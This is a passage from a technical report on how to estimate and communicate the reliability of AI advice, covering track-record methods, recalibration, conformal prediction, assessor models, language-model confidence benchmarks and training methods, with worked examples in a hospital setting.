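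The method was used in practice on ships that hold their position automatically, where a neural network warned the operator of drift, and ICM reached 87% accuracy. An earlier paper, *ICM* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018), tested a network for the same task that was right 97% of the time. If the two networks were equally good, always reporting high confidence would have scored higher than ICM on this measure. The 2018 version did beat a second model trained to predict whether the network would be right.

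ICM can also adapt to changes in the data. When the researchers abruptly shifted the data in an artificial task, ICM adjusted almost as well as a model retrained after every case. ICM can adapt this way only if correct answers arrive promptly. At a hospital that confirms diagnoses weeks later, the memory would still reflect the old patients for weeks after the new ones arrived.

### Support for the advice and the system's own errors

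ICM measures whether the present advice would have been right in similar past cases, not how often the system was wrong in them. The abstract of the 2018 paper says the measure is based on errors that the model "made in the past", but the formula counts the cases whose correct answer matches the present output, whatever the system answered at the time. The 2020 version doesn't store the old outputs. Its message to users can therefore say that the advice "was correct" in 17 cases where the system gave different advice.

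The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose the system's past answers on the 20 similar images were as follows:

| | System flagged it | System cleared it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| No pneumothorax | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The system was right on 9 + 2 = 11 images, so its error rate on images like this one is 9 out of 20, or 45%. Its alarm still has strong support, because most patients with such images had a pneumothorax. If the system had cleared the image instead, ICM would have given −0.7, but the error rate would still have been 45%.

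To calculate the error rate, the hospital has to store the system's answer in each case (aᵢ) with the correct answer (tᵢ). It then finds the k most similar cases as before and divides the number of those cases where aᵢ ≠ tᵢ by k. The 2018 version of ICM already stores both answers, so only the count would need to change.

A third count is more useful than either for a doctor deciding about an alarm. Of the similar images that the system flagged, 9 out of 10 showed a pneumothorax. This takes both the image and the system's answer into account, but it rests on only ten cases, so its 95% interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%.

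ICM in effect checks the system's diagnosis against that of a much simpler method, which relies only on resemblance. It can be a poor measure of a system that is more accurate than that method. If a patient with a rare disease has an image much like those of 20 patients with a common one, and the system correctly diagnoses the rare disease, ICM will give −1. A record of how often the system has been right on such images would be fairer.

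These counts all depend on how the algorithm measures similarity. Ordinary geometric distance may be enough for a few well-chosen measurements, such as age and blood pressure. It often isn't enough for images, because shifting a picture slightly changes many pixels without changing the diagnosis. A neural network can learn a better measure, but van der Waa and colleagues warn that users may then be unable to understand why the algorithm chose those cases. The measure also determines the reference class. If it gives more weight to the X-ray machine than to age, the cases nearest to an image from a portable machine will be other images from portable machines.

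### Recalibration on local data

Recalibration uses a much cruder measure of similarity, in which two cases are alike if the system stated the same confidence in both. It leaves the model alone, unlike training methods that change what the model states, and corrects its figures afterwards. Here are three ways to calculate the corrected figures from a fictional log of 400 answers:

| Stated confidence | Right | Simple sorting | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling |
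|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22 of 40 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 70% | 42 of 60 | 70% | 67.5% | 64% |
| 80% | 66 of 100 | 66% | 67.5% | 73% |
| 90% | 164 of 200 | 82% | 82% | 80% |

Simple sorting uses the observed frequencies without adjustment. In this log, an answer given 80% confidence therefore looks less reliable than one given 70%, probably by chance.

Isotonic regression adds the rule that higher stated confidence may never lead to a lower corrected figure. Where the observed frequencies break this rule, it merges the neighbouring groups. Here, the merged group has 108 right out of 160, or 67.5%.

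Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the whole log. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, a and b:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × stated confidence)).

Platt scaling can work with a short log because all 400 answers help set those two numbers. It will be wrong wherever the true relationship doesn't follow such a curve. In that case, isotonic regression is the better choice if the log is long enough.

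All of these corrections give the same figure to any two answers with the same stated confidence. Suppose the 200 answers given with 90% confidence include 160 about adults, of which 144 were right, and 40 about children, of which 20 were right. The corrected figure of 82% is too low for adults (90%) and far too high for children (50%). It also becomes inaccurate if the mix of patients changes. If the hospital opens a children's ward and children become half of these cases, answers given with 90% confidence will be right only 70% of the time, even though the system is no less accurate for either group.

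### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a probability, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. The usual version works as follows for a guarantee of 90%:

1. Take past cases that the model was not trained on, say 99 of them, and look up the probability that the model gave to the correct answer in each.
2. Score each case as 1 minus that probability, so that a high score means that the correct answer surprised the model.
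3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as a threshold. (The general rule is to multiply the number of cases plus one by 0.9 and round up.)
4. For a new case, list every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the list includes every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives an image 0.70 for a pneumothorax, 0.20 for a skin fold and 0.06 for an air-filled cyst, the list would include the pneumothorax and the skin fold. A clearer image might have only one diagnosis on its list.

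The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. A bad model produces longer lists. But if the hospital buys a new X-ray machine, the ranks are no longer equally likely and the guarantee fails, and nothing in the lists shows that it has.

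The 90% is an average over both the past cases that the hospital happened to draw and its future patients. With 99 past cases, the long-run rate at one hospital typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. The rate can also differ between groups of patients. A method could include the right answer for 94% of adults and only 74% of children and still reach 90% overall if a fifth of the patients were children.

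A doctor would prefer a guarantee for the patient in front of them. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2021), by Barber, Candès and colleagues, shows why no method can give a useful one without assumptions about the data. When patients differ on continuous measurements such as blood pressure, no past patient exactly matches the present one, so the record cannot rule out that this patient is an exception. Building on earlier proofs, the paper explains that a method predicting a number, such as length of stay, could give every patient this guarantee only by predicting ranges that are infinitely wide on average.

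Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee of 90% within every group that makes up at least, say, 5% of cases. One crude solution is to aim for 99.5% overall. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most 0.5/5, or 10%, of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no assumption-free method can do much better, so protecting every group of that size requires very wide ranges for everybody. The ranges can be narrower if someone names in advance a limited collection of groups to protect.

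### Calibration in many groups at once

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Multicalibration* (2018), applies the same idea to probabilities. Someone lists the groups that matter, which may overlap, and the method adjusts the probabilities until they are calibrated within each group, for example among children and among images from portable machines.

The algorithm looks within each group for cases that share a stated figure different from their observed frequency, changes the figure for those cases, and then checks all the groups again. In the fictional log, it would change the stated 82% to 50% for the children and 90% for the adults. Each correction improves the Brier score by the share of cases it affects times the square of the gap. The children are 40 of the 400 cases and their gap is 32 points, so their correction improves the score by 0.1 × 0.32²,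 or about 0.010.

The process must end because each correction lowers the Brier score, which cannot fall below zero. If the algorithm corrects only gaps of at least 10 points that affect at least 5% of cases, each correction lowers the score by at least 0.0005. Starting from a score of 0.2, it can therefore make at most 400 corrections.

Multicalibration removes the need to choose between two overlapping reference classes, such as portable machines and patients over 75, because it requires the figures to be right on average for each. It doesn't ensure that they are right on average for the few patients in both groups, unless that combination is also checked as a group of its own and has enough cases. Checking twenty groups at ten levels of confidence means estimating 200 frequencies, far too many for a log of 400 answers.

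### Separate models that predict failure

An assessor is a separate model that predicts where another model will fail. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) traces the concept to a 2022 paper by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. To build one, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record which it gets right, and train the assessor on that record. The assessor then gives a probability of success for each new question, generalising from the whole record instead of looking up the 20 nearest cases.

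*PredictaBoard*, a benchmark for assessors, hides the model's answers from them. This avoids running the model on questions it will predictably fail, and it prevents a persuasive wrong answer from misleading the assessor. The benchmark scores each pair of model and assessor by the share of questions they can accept while keeping errors below a limit such as 5%. A less accurate model can score higher if its failures are easier to predict.

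How an assessor represents a question determines which past questions it treats as similar. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, compared three representations, using the results of 15 language models on about 16,000 questions. One assessor used ratings of what each question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science, mostly on scales from 0 to 5 and above. Another used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The third was a language model trained on the text of the questions. These are their average AUROCs, weighted towards the more accurate models:

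| Test questions | Rated demands | Word embeddings | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks as in training | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, how the questions were represented hardly mattered. On new benchmarks, the assessor that used the questions' wording did slightly worse than chance, while the one that used their difficulty still worked fairly well. A flat track record, which assigns every question the same average accuracy, would score 0.5 in every row.

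Other assessors do see the answer. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the graded answers of eight language models to exam questions. They compared its predictions with the target model's own confidence, measured as the probability that the model gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, used a much simpler predictor, which counted features such as hedging words in the reasoning a model wrote while judging whether it could answer. Its rival was the share of 20 attempts in which the model judged that it could. *Local or Escalate?* (2026) studied speech models that must either answer a question or pass it on, and trained a predictor on their internal activity. The AUROCs were:

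| Model and questions | Own confidence | Trained predictor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B, exam questions | 0.58 | 0.85 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Phi-3-mini, exam questions | 0.64 | 0.88 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B, exam questions | 0.86 | 0.88 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Gemini Flash, legal questions | 0.47 | 0.79 | Moran and Whiting |
| GPT-4o, exam questions | 0.63 | 0.71 | Moran and Whiting |
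| Llama 3.1-70B, scientific coding | 0.59 | 0.54 | Moran and Whiting |
| Speech models, English questions | 0.55 | 0.78 | *Local or Escalate?* |

The trained predictors usually did better, often by a wide margin. But the margin almost disappeared for Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model and the strongest of the three that Xiao and colleagues tested this way. None of the models in the table is among the strongest of late 2026, so the results don't show how large the advantage would be for those.

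Much of the advantage also has little to do with the target model's track record. An assessor that sees the answer can judge it from its own knowledge of the subject, much as ICM gives a second opinion. When Xiao and colleagues removed the target model's name from a version that saw only the chosen option, the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.847. Moran and Whiting found that different models' judgments of which factual questions are hard largely agree. In all seven comparisons, the average judgment of all the models predicted one model's success at least about as well as that model's own repeated judgments did.

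Models seem to have some private information about their own reliability. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained predictors on the internal activity of three small models as they read a question, to tell whether a model would answer correctly. A model's own activity was generally no better for this than another model's, but the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, which could hide a difference. On the factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, predictions from a model's own activity were about 5% better. There was no such advantage in mathematics.

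Past results can also show how much weight to give a model's different ratings of itself. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models rate each of their answers on confidence and six other qualities, such as the effort the task took and their ability to do it. A predictor trained on past results using all seven ratings had a higher AUROC than one trained on confidence alone, by 0.11 on hard tasks for proprietary models and 0.17 for open ones. Averaging the ratings, without using past results to weight them, gave worse predictions than confidence alone.

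Xiao and colleagues also tried adding similar past cases to the assessor's prompt, using the five graded answers by the same target model that were most similar to the answer being judged. With Qwen3-32B as the assessor and Gemma3-27B as the target, this raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.80. It didn't help when the smaller Qwen3-8B was the assessor, so retrieving relevant cases helps only if the assessor can use them.

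An overseer can't assume an assessor built elsewhere will work on local questions. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) concludes that people should test a language model on the specific thing it will predict, because success at predicting one item in a dataset often doesn't carry over to another. When Xiao and colleagues moved their assessor from exam questions to trivia, it still separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.90, but its probabilities were off by 10.5 percentage points on average. Recalibrating it on 5% of the trivia data, roughly 700 graded answers, cut that gap to 3.1 points. Recalibration could not have fixed the assessor based on word embeddings, because its scores no longer separated right answers from wrong ones on new benchmarks.

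## How well language models state their own confidence

Stated confidence is worth reporting only if it gives an overseer more information than the model's overall error rate on the same questions. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides data for that comparison for 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model answered 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions three times and gave its probability of being right as a whole number from 0 to 100. Equal numbers of questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, particular words in well-known books, and practically unknowable facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

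Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random among the four options and reports 25% confidence. A model can score worse than this guesser even if it is perfectly calibrated and far more accurate. For example, a model that is right 67% of the time and always reports 67% scores 0.22. The guesser scores better because it is wrong 75% of the time, which makes it easier to predict whether its answers are right.

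An overseer deciding whether to trust a model's answers needs a different comparison. If the model is right with frequency a, a flat track record scores a(1 − a). These are the scores for seven of the models:

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score, stated confidence | Brier score, flat track record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
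| GPT-5, standard effort | 77% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

By this standard, stated confidence was more informative than a flat track record for 12 of the 15 models, about equally informative for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and less informative for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For the two leading models, stated confidence improved on the flat record by 0.079 for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 0.040 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. More of Gemini 3.1 Pro's good score came from being right more often.

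These gains look larger than most sites should expect because the test mixes different kinds of questions, while cases at one hospital are usually more alike. A model can do well on this test by stating high confidence in its arithmetic and 25% for the kiosk, and a track record sorted by type of question would capture some of that difference. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of these, but newer models aren't always better calibrated. Flash-Lite was one of Google's most recent models when it came last.

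ffrench-Constant and colleagues recount that two groups found in 2022 that models could express calibrated confidence when prompted suitably. A 2023 study found that stated confidence was often too high, but that more capable models tended to be better calibrated.

### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, where they got 59% right, but mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well.

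Those tests differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built one, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. A model receives a person's sex and current age and guesses their age at death. It then states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the actual probability. For the one-year range, the models stated 34% on average, but the actual probability was under 10%. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92%.

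Psychologists found in the 1970s that people also tend to be underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, and they call this the hard-easy effect. It can occur without a general tendency to overstate confidence if confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. For example, if a model's accuracy falls from 95% on easy questions to 55% on hard ones while its confidence falls only from 85% to 75%, it is underconfident by 10 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 20 points on the hard ones.

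This makes it risky to use a correction worked out elsewhere. Suppose a vendor tests a model on easy cases, finds it 10 points underconfident and raises all its stated confidence levels by 10 points. If the model was already 20 points overconfident on a hospital's harder cases, it will now be 30 points overconfident on them.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering stated their confidence much more accurately on LifeEval than other models did. Michael and colleagues measured this by expected calibration error, the most common measure in this research, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The error averaged 4 percentage points for the five reasoning models and 15 for the other six. The correlation between stated confidence and the actual probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the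 others.

Claude Haiku 3 had the weakest result, stating about 80% confidence on average. Its overconfidence rose almost one for one with difficulty, so its stated confidence hardly changed as difficulty increased. In the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, more reasoning also improved GPT-5's Brier score from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but the score was slightly worse (0.121) at high effort.

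### How the question is put

Stated confidence also depends on things that have no bearing on whether the answer is right. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The only difference was whether the answer appeared in the model's own part of the conversation or in the user's. They ran this on six open models with MMLU, a large set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and then on GPT-5.2. The models were more confident in the answer when it appeared as their own:

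| Way of asking | Six open models, average | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word "true" | 16 points | 8 points |
| A percentage | 18 points | 11 points |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 27 points | 22 points |

The researchers inserted each of the four options in turn instead of letting the models choose, so the effect comes from where the answer appears in the conversation. Only one of the four can be right, so a consistent model's confidence in them would add up to 100%. For the open models, it totaled 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

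Kim and Kang showed that changing the prompt can reverse whether stated confidence or token probability is better calibrated. They also tested how models rate answers supplied by someone else. Many trivia questions have several accepted forms of the correct answer, and models gave the standard form 11 points more confidence than the first listed alternative, although both were right. Models gave a correct answer only 6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong one, and in 22% of pairs they gave it less.

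Measured calibration also depends on how answers are marked. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with the reference answer, measured accuracy fell by 11 points, so the same stated confidence looked more overconfident. They also found that a correction fitted to token probabilities under one prompt did not work under another. A site should therefore measure calibration with the same prompt and definition of an error that it will use in practice.

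Models also round their figures heavily. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the figures from models without reasoning were multiples of 5, compared with 61% for reasoning models. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different figures when classifying a set of film reviews as positive or negative. More than half of its figures were exactly 95%. An overseer can't use the figure to choose among answers that have the same one.

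The same researchers got finer-grained confidence scores by averaging all the scores the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. If a model has a 60% chance of writing 95 and a 40% chance of writing 85, the average is 91. Averaging gave a 2.3-point improvement on their measure of how well confidence identifies answers to reject, and it took no extra computation. But it requires token probabilities, which many commercial models no longer return.

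### Why models are overconfident

One proposed cause is the way developers grade models. Many tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points more on average than abstaining, so a model trained or selected by such tests should always guess. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Kalai and others, showed that training favours even a wrong answer over admitting ignorance.

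Deducting points for wrong answers would change the incentive to guess. With a deduction of k points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). This threshold is 50% for a one-point deduction and 75% for a three-point deduction.

This argument explains why models guess, but it explains less well why they state high confidence in their guesses, because a test that counts only right answers ignores the stated confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, report the effect of rewarding the open model Qwen3-8B only for correct answers to maths problems. Its calibration error fell from 34 to 32 points on maths and rose from 47 to 52 on other subjects. Both changes are small compared with the overconfidence the model already had before this training.

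A second cause is post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models before and after post-training, using the probabilities of the answer letters on MMLU. Accuracy rose by about 4 points, but calibration error rose by 13, and putting the question in chat format added almost 3 more. For Gemma 3 27B, the error rose from 10 points to 25. They cite research finding that reward models, which stand in for human raters during this training, tend to score confident answers highly whether or not the answers are right.

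Post-training can't fully explain why stated confidence is poorly calibrated, though. When the researchers asked for percentages instead of reading token probabilities, the models were already badly calibrated before post-training. The error for Qwen3 30B was 40 points before post-training and 68 points after.

A third explanation is that models represent their accuracy and their stated confidence separately in their internal activity. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured how often a model answered each question correctly in 50 attempts. In one model, a simple predictor that read the internal activity had a correlation of 0.80 with those success rates, although nobody had asked the model about its confidence. The directions for accuracy and stated confidence were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine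 similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

The relationship became worse when a model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one response. With a second method for finding the two directions, their similarity reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 when it did both. The prompt asked for the rating before the solution, so the model couldn't use its reasoning to improve the rating. This result is therefore consistent with the good results of reasoning models.

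In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced high stated confidence in two even smaller models to a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. They selected cases in which the model was confident in a wrong answer and became much less confident when the correct answer was substituted. In one of the models, substituting a different wrong answer lowered confidence nearly as much (by 7.7 on their internal measure, against 8.5 for the correct answer). In these cases, the components responded much more to whether the answer was the model's own than to whether it was right. This fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models were more confident in answers that appeared in their own part of the conversation.

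### Training models to state better figures

If ordinary training gives no reward for honest confidence, developers can add one. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a version of the Brier score. Before a model writes its confidence, it assigns a probability to each percentage from 0 to 100. The training penalty is the squared gap between each percentage and the outcome, averaged using those probabilities as weights. Suppose an answer is wrong, and the model has a 90% chance of writing 99 and a 10% chance of writing 5. The penalty is 0.9 × 0.99² + 0.1 × 0.05², or about 0.88. It would be 0.0025 if the model were certain to write 5. As with the ordinary Brier score, the model minimizes its average penalty by writing the percentage closest to its true chance of being right.

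Li and colleagues trained three small models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and also tested them on four sets they had not trained on. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points, before and after training:

| Model | HotpotQA | Average of four other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 → 4 | 23 → 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63 → 42 | 31 → 25 |
| Ministral-8B | 68 → 10 | 38 → 21 |

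Every model also improved on the other tests, but by much less. On school maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B's error barely fell, from 13.1 points to 13.0.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own attempts, can include a similar penalty. A method called RLCR uses the reward z − (c − z)², where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If a model has a 40% chance of being right, claiming certainty gives an average reward of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2, while stating 40% gives 0.16. Under a reward for correctness alone, both would average 0.4. RLCR still rewards guessing, because a guess with honestly stated confidence averages more than zero, but overstating confidence lowers the average reward.

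Wang and colleagues found a weakness in this approach. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence figures that the model tries, and before such training, the three models they examined stated confidence below 50% in fewer than one in 20 responses. The less often a model states a figure, the less each round of training can change that frequency. Even after RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39% lower on a harder set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

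Their remedy, CalibSFT, first teaches the model to use the whole range of confidence levels. The researchers collect 50 attempts at each question and give each attempt a target confidence: the average of the model's success rate on the question and the outcome of that attempt (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem in 20 of 50 attempts, the target is 70% for a correct attempt and 20% for a wrong one. They then train the model on equal numbers of examples for each target.

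All the training used maths problems, and the tests included eight sets of maths problems and eight on other subjects:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Calibration error, maths | AUROC, maths | Calibration error, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 34 | 0.72 | 47 | 0.66 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 32 | 0.73 | 52 | 0.64 |
| CalibSFT only | 14 | 0.80 | 25 | 0.61 |
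| RLCR only | 14 | 0.82 | 31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 9 | 0.86 | 18 | 0.71 |

The combination was best on every measure and did not reduce accuracy on either group of tests. Wang and colleagues also improved calibration and discrimination with four other forms of reinforcement learning. They report that discrimination did not improve during RLCR training, which is puzzling because in their results it is well above that of the untrained model.

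On other subjects, even a trained model can do worse than a flat track record. After RLCR alone, Qwen3-8B was right 44% of the time on those subjects and had a Brier score of 0.311. A flat record for each of the eight tests would have averaged at most 0.246. When CalibSFT came before RLCR, the model scored 0.232 and a flat record would have averaged at most 0.248, so it isn't clear which was better.

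Training can also fail. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) followed a preregistered plan to train Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that gave nearly all its answers with close to maximum confidence. The confidence targets were based on how often the model answered each trivia question correctly in ten attempts. To avoid teaching it wrong answers, the plan excluded questions where its most frequent answer was wrong. This left almost only high targets, so the training data had almost no examples of when to state low confidence. Training lowered the AUROC of the model's stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.509, close to chance, and its accuracy from 57% to 50%.

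Cacioli then put the excluded questions back, which was not part of the registered plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. A control model that received the same targets in random order stayed at chance, so the improvement came from the targets and not just from practice in writing percentages. But accuracy still fell by 7.5 points, and the model now gave almost no figures other than 5% and 95%. On MMLU, which it had not trained on, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

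### Correcting the figure without retraining

Most users of commercial models can't retrain them, but they can change how they ask for the model's confidence. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* proposes a method called DINCO, based on the finding that models are more likely to accept a suggested claim when they have little information about the subject. The model writes several alternatives to its original answer, rates its confidence in each answer separately, and divides its confidence in the original by the total for all the answers. For example, if it gives 90% to a pneumothorax, its original answer, 60% to a skin fold and 50% to an air-filled cyst, the total is 200% and the corrected figure for the pneumothorax is 45%.

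DINCO also accounts for how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. With ten runs of the model, it outperformed a method that used 100 runs and relied only on this repetition. The division makes sense only for answers that exclude each other, and it depends on the model generating the right alternatives. If the model never generates the true diagnosis, the corrected figure can still be far too high.

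The finding about a model's own answers suggests an even simpler correction: present the answer as the user's when asking for a rating. On MMLU, this lowered the calibration error of the six open models by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on how the researchers asked. That result overstates the benefit, because the researchers had the models rate all four options to each question. Three of the four are always wrong, so anything that makes a model less confident about everything will improve its calibration on this test. The gains were smaller on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (6 to 8 points), and on school maths problems (8 to 14 points). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do not report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the new ratings separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

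Researchers with access to a model's internals can adjust its internal activity, a technique called steering. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap*, a predictor uses this activity to estimate how likely the model is to solve a problem. The researchers then shift the activity along a direction associated with confidence, by an amount meant to make the model's stated confidence match the estimate. On a set of maths problems, this reduced calibration error from 15 points to 4 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 35 to 3 for Mistral-7B and from 36 to 11 for Qwen2.5-7B.

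This method also relies on a track record, because the predictor learns from graded answers. It requires averaging 50 stated confidence figures per question. The researchers showed that a direction found on maths problems can raise or lower stated confidence on other subjects. That doesn't establish that the predictor could correctly estimate how far to move the figure on those subjects, and they measured the calibration gains only on maths.

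Zhao and colleagues steered the components they had identified, using a single strength for every question, and compared the result with ordinary recalibration, including Platt scaling. These are the calibration errors, in percentage points:

| Model and questions | Uncorrected | Best steering | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA (trivia) | 56.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen (web searches) | 50.7 | 8.8 | 3.6 |
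| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 17.6 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen (web searches) | 55.5 | 10.3 | 1.6 |

Platt scaling did better than steering in all four cases, even though the researchers chose the steering strength that worked best on the questions they were grading. They used steering to confirm which components cause the overconfidence, and they do not present it as the better correction. Platt scaling learned from at least 1,800 graded answers from the same set of questions, which a new site would not have, though it can work with far fewer.

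Steering can also remove useful information from a model's confidence. For Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, a stronger steering setting had a calibration error of 2 points and a Brier score of 0.161. A weaker setting had a larger calibration error, 6 points, but a better Brier score, 0.146. Steering did not change the answers, so the uncertainty of the outcomes was the same in both settings. The confidence under the stronger setting must therefore have been worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

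### Which faults a site can correct itself

Overconfidence is the more conspicuous fault in these tests, but it is also the easier one to correct. The model that Cacioli trained in the second attempt is a convenient example, because it used only two figures. Its answers with 95% confidence were right 77% of the time, and those with 5% confidence were right 22% of the time. A site with a log of such answers could replace 95% with 77% and 5% with 22%. Applied to the roughly 1,000 test questions, the three kinds of report would have scored as follows:

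| Report | Figures given | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Flat track record | 50% for every answer | 0.250 |
| Stated confidence | 5% or 95% | 0.206 |
| Recalibrated confidence | 22% or 77% | 0.175 |

The same correction would have helped the original model little. About 98% of its answers had close to the maximum confidence, and 57% of all its answers were right. Recalibration would have changed nearly every confidence figure to about 57%, which is just the model's overall track record. Better discrimination between right and wrong answers has to come from the model, a different way of questioning it, or a separate predictor such as an assessor.

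When a repaired model moves to new tasks, the clearest decline is also in discrimination. With CalibSFT and RLCR together, the AUROC was 0.86 on maths and 0.71 on other subjects, only a little above the untrained model's 0.66. The AUROC of Cacioli's model fell from 0.774 on trivia to 0.616 on exam questions. Calibration also gets worse on new tasks, but a site can correct it again once it has collected enough outcomes.

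Training can improve a model's calibration while making its discrimination worse. On subjects other than maths, CalibSFT alone cut the calibration error of Qwen3-8B from 47 points to 25, but AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. A new site with no record of outcomes might prefer the CalibSFT version because its stated confidence is less exaggerated. A site with a few hundred graded answers could correct the exaggeration in either version, and would then be better off with the original model because its confidence is a better guide to which answers need checking.

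## Experiments on people who receive these reports

A reliability figure is useful only if overseers make better decisions with it. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) is the closest test of whether a track record or case-by-case confidence helps them more. In a flight simulator, 30 instructor pilots used a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice building up on the aircraft. Half knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence in its ability to do the task. Each pilot flew 28 approaches.

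The pilots with the running display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. They also estimated the system's accuracy more precisely, even though the other group knew its overall reliability and nothing else about it.

A pilot can't tell from a single overall figure which of 28 approaches needs extra caution. The result is therefore good evidence for giving pilots information that varies from case to case, but it doesn't show that this information has to come from the system's own confidence. A track record sorted by flying conditions would also have varied between approaches, and McGuirl and Sarter did not test one.

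### When overall accuracy has more influence

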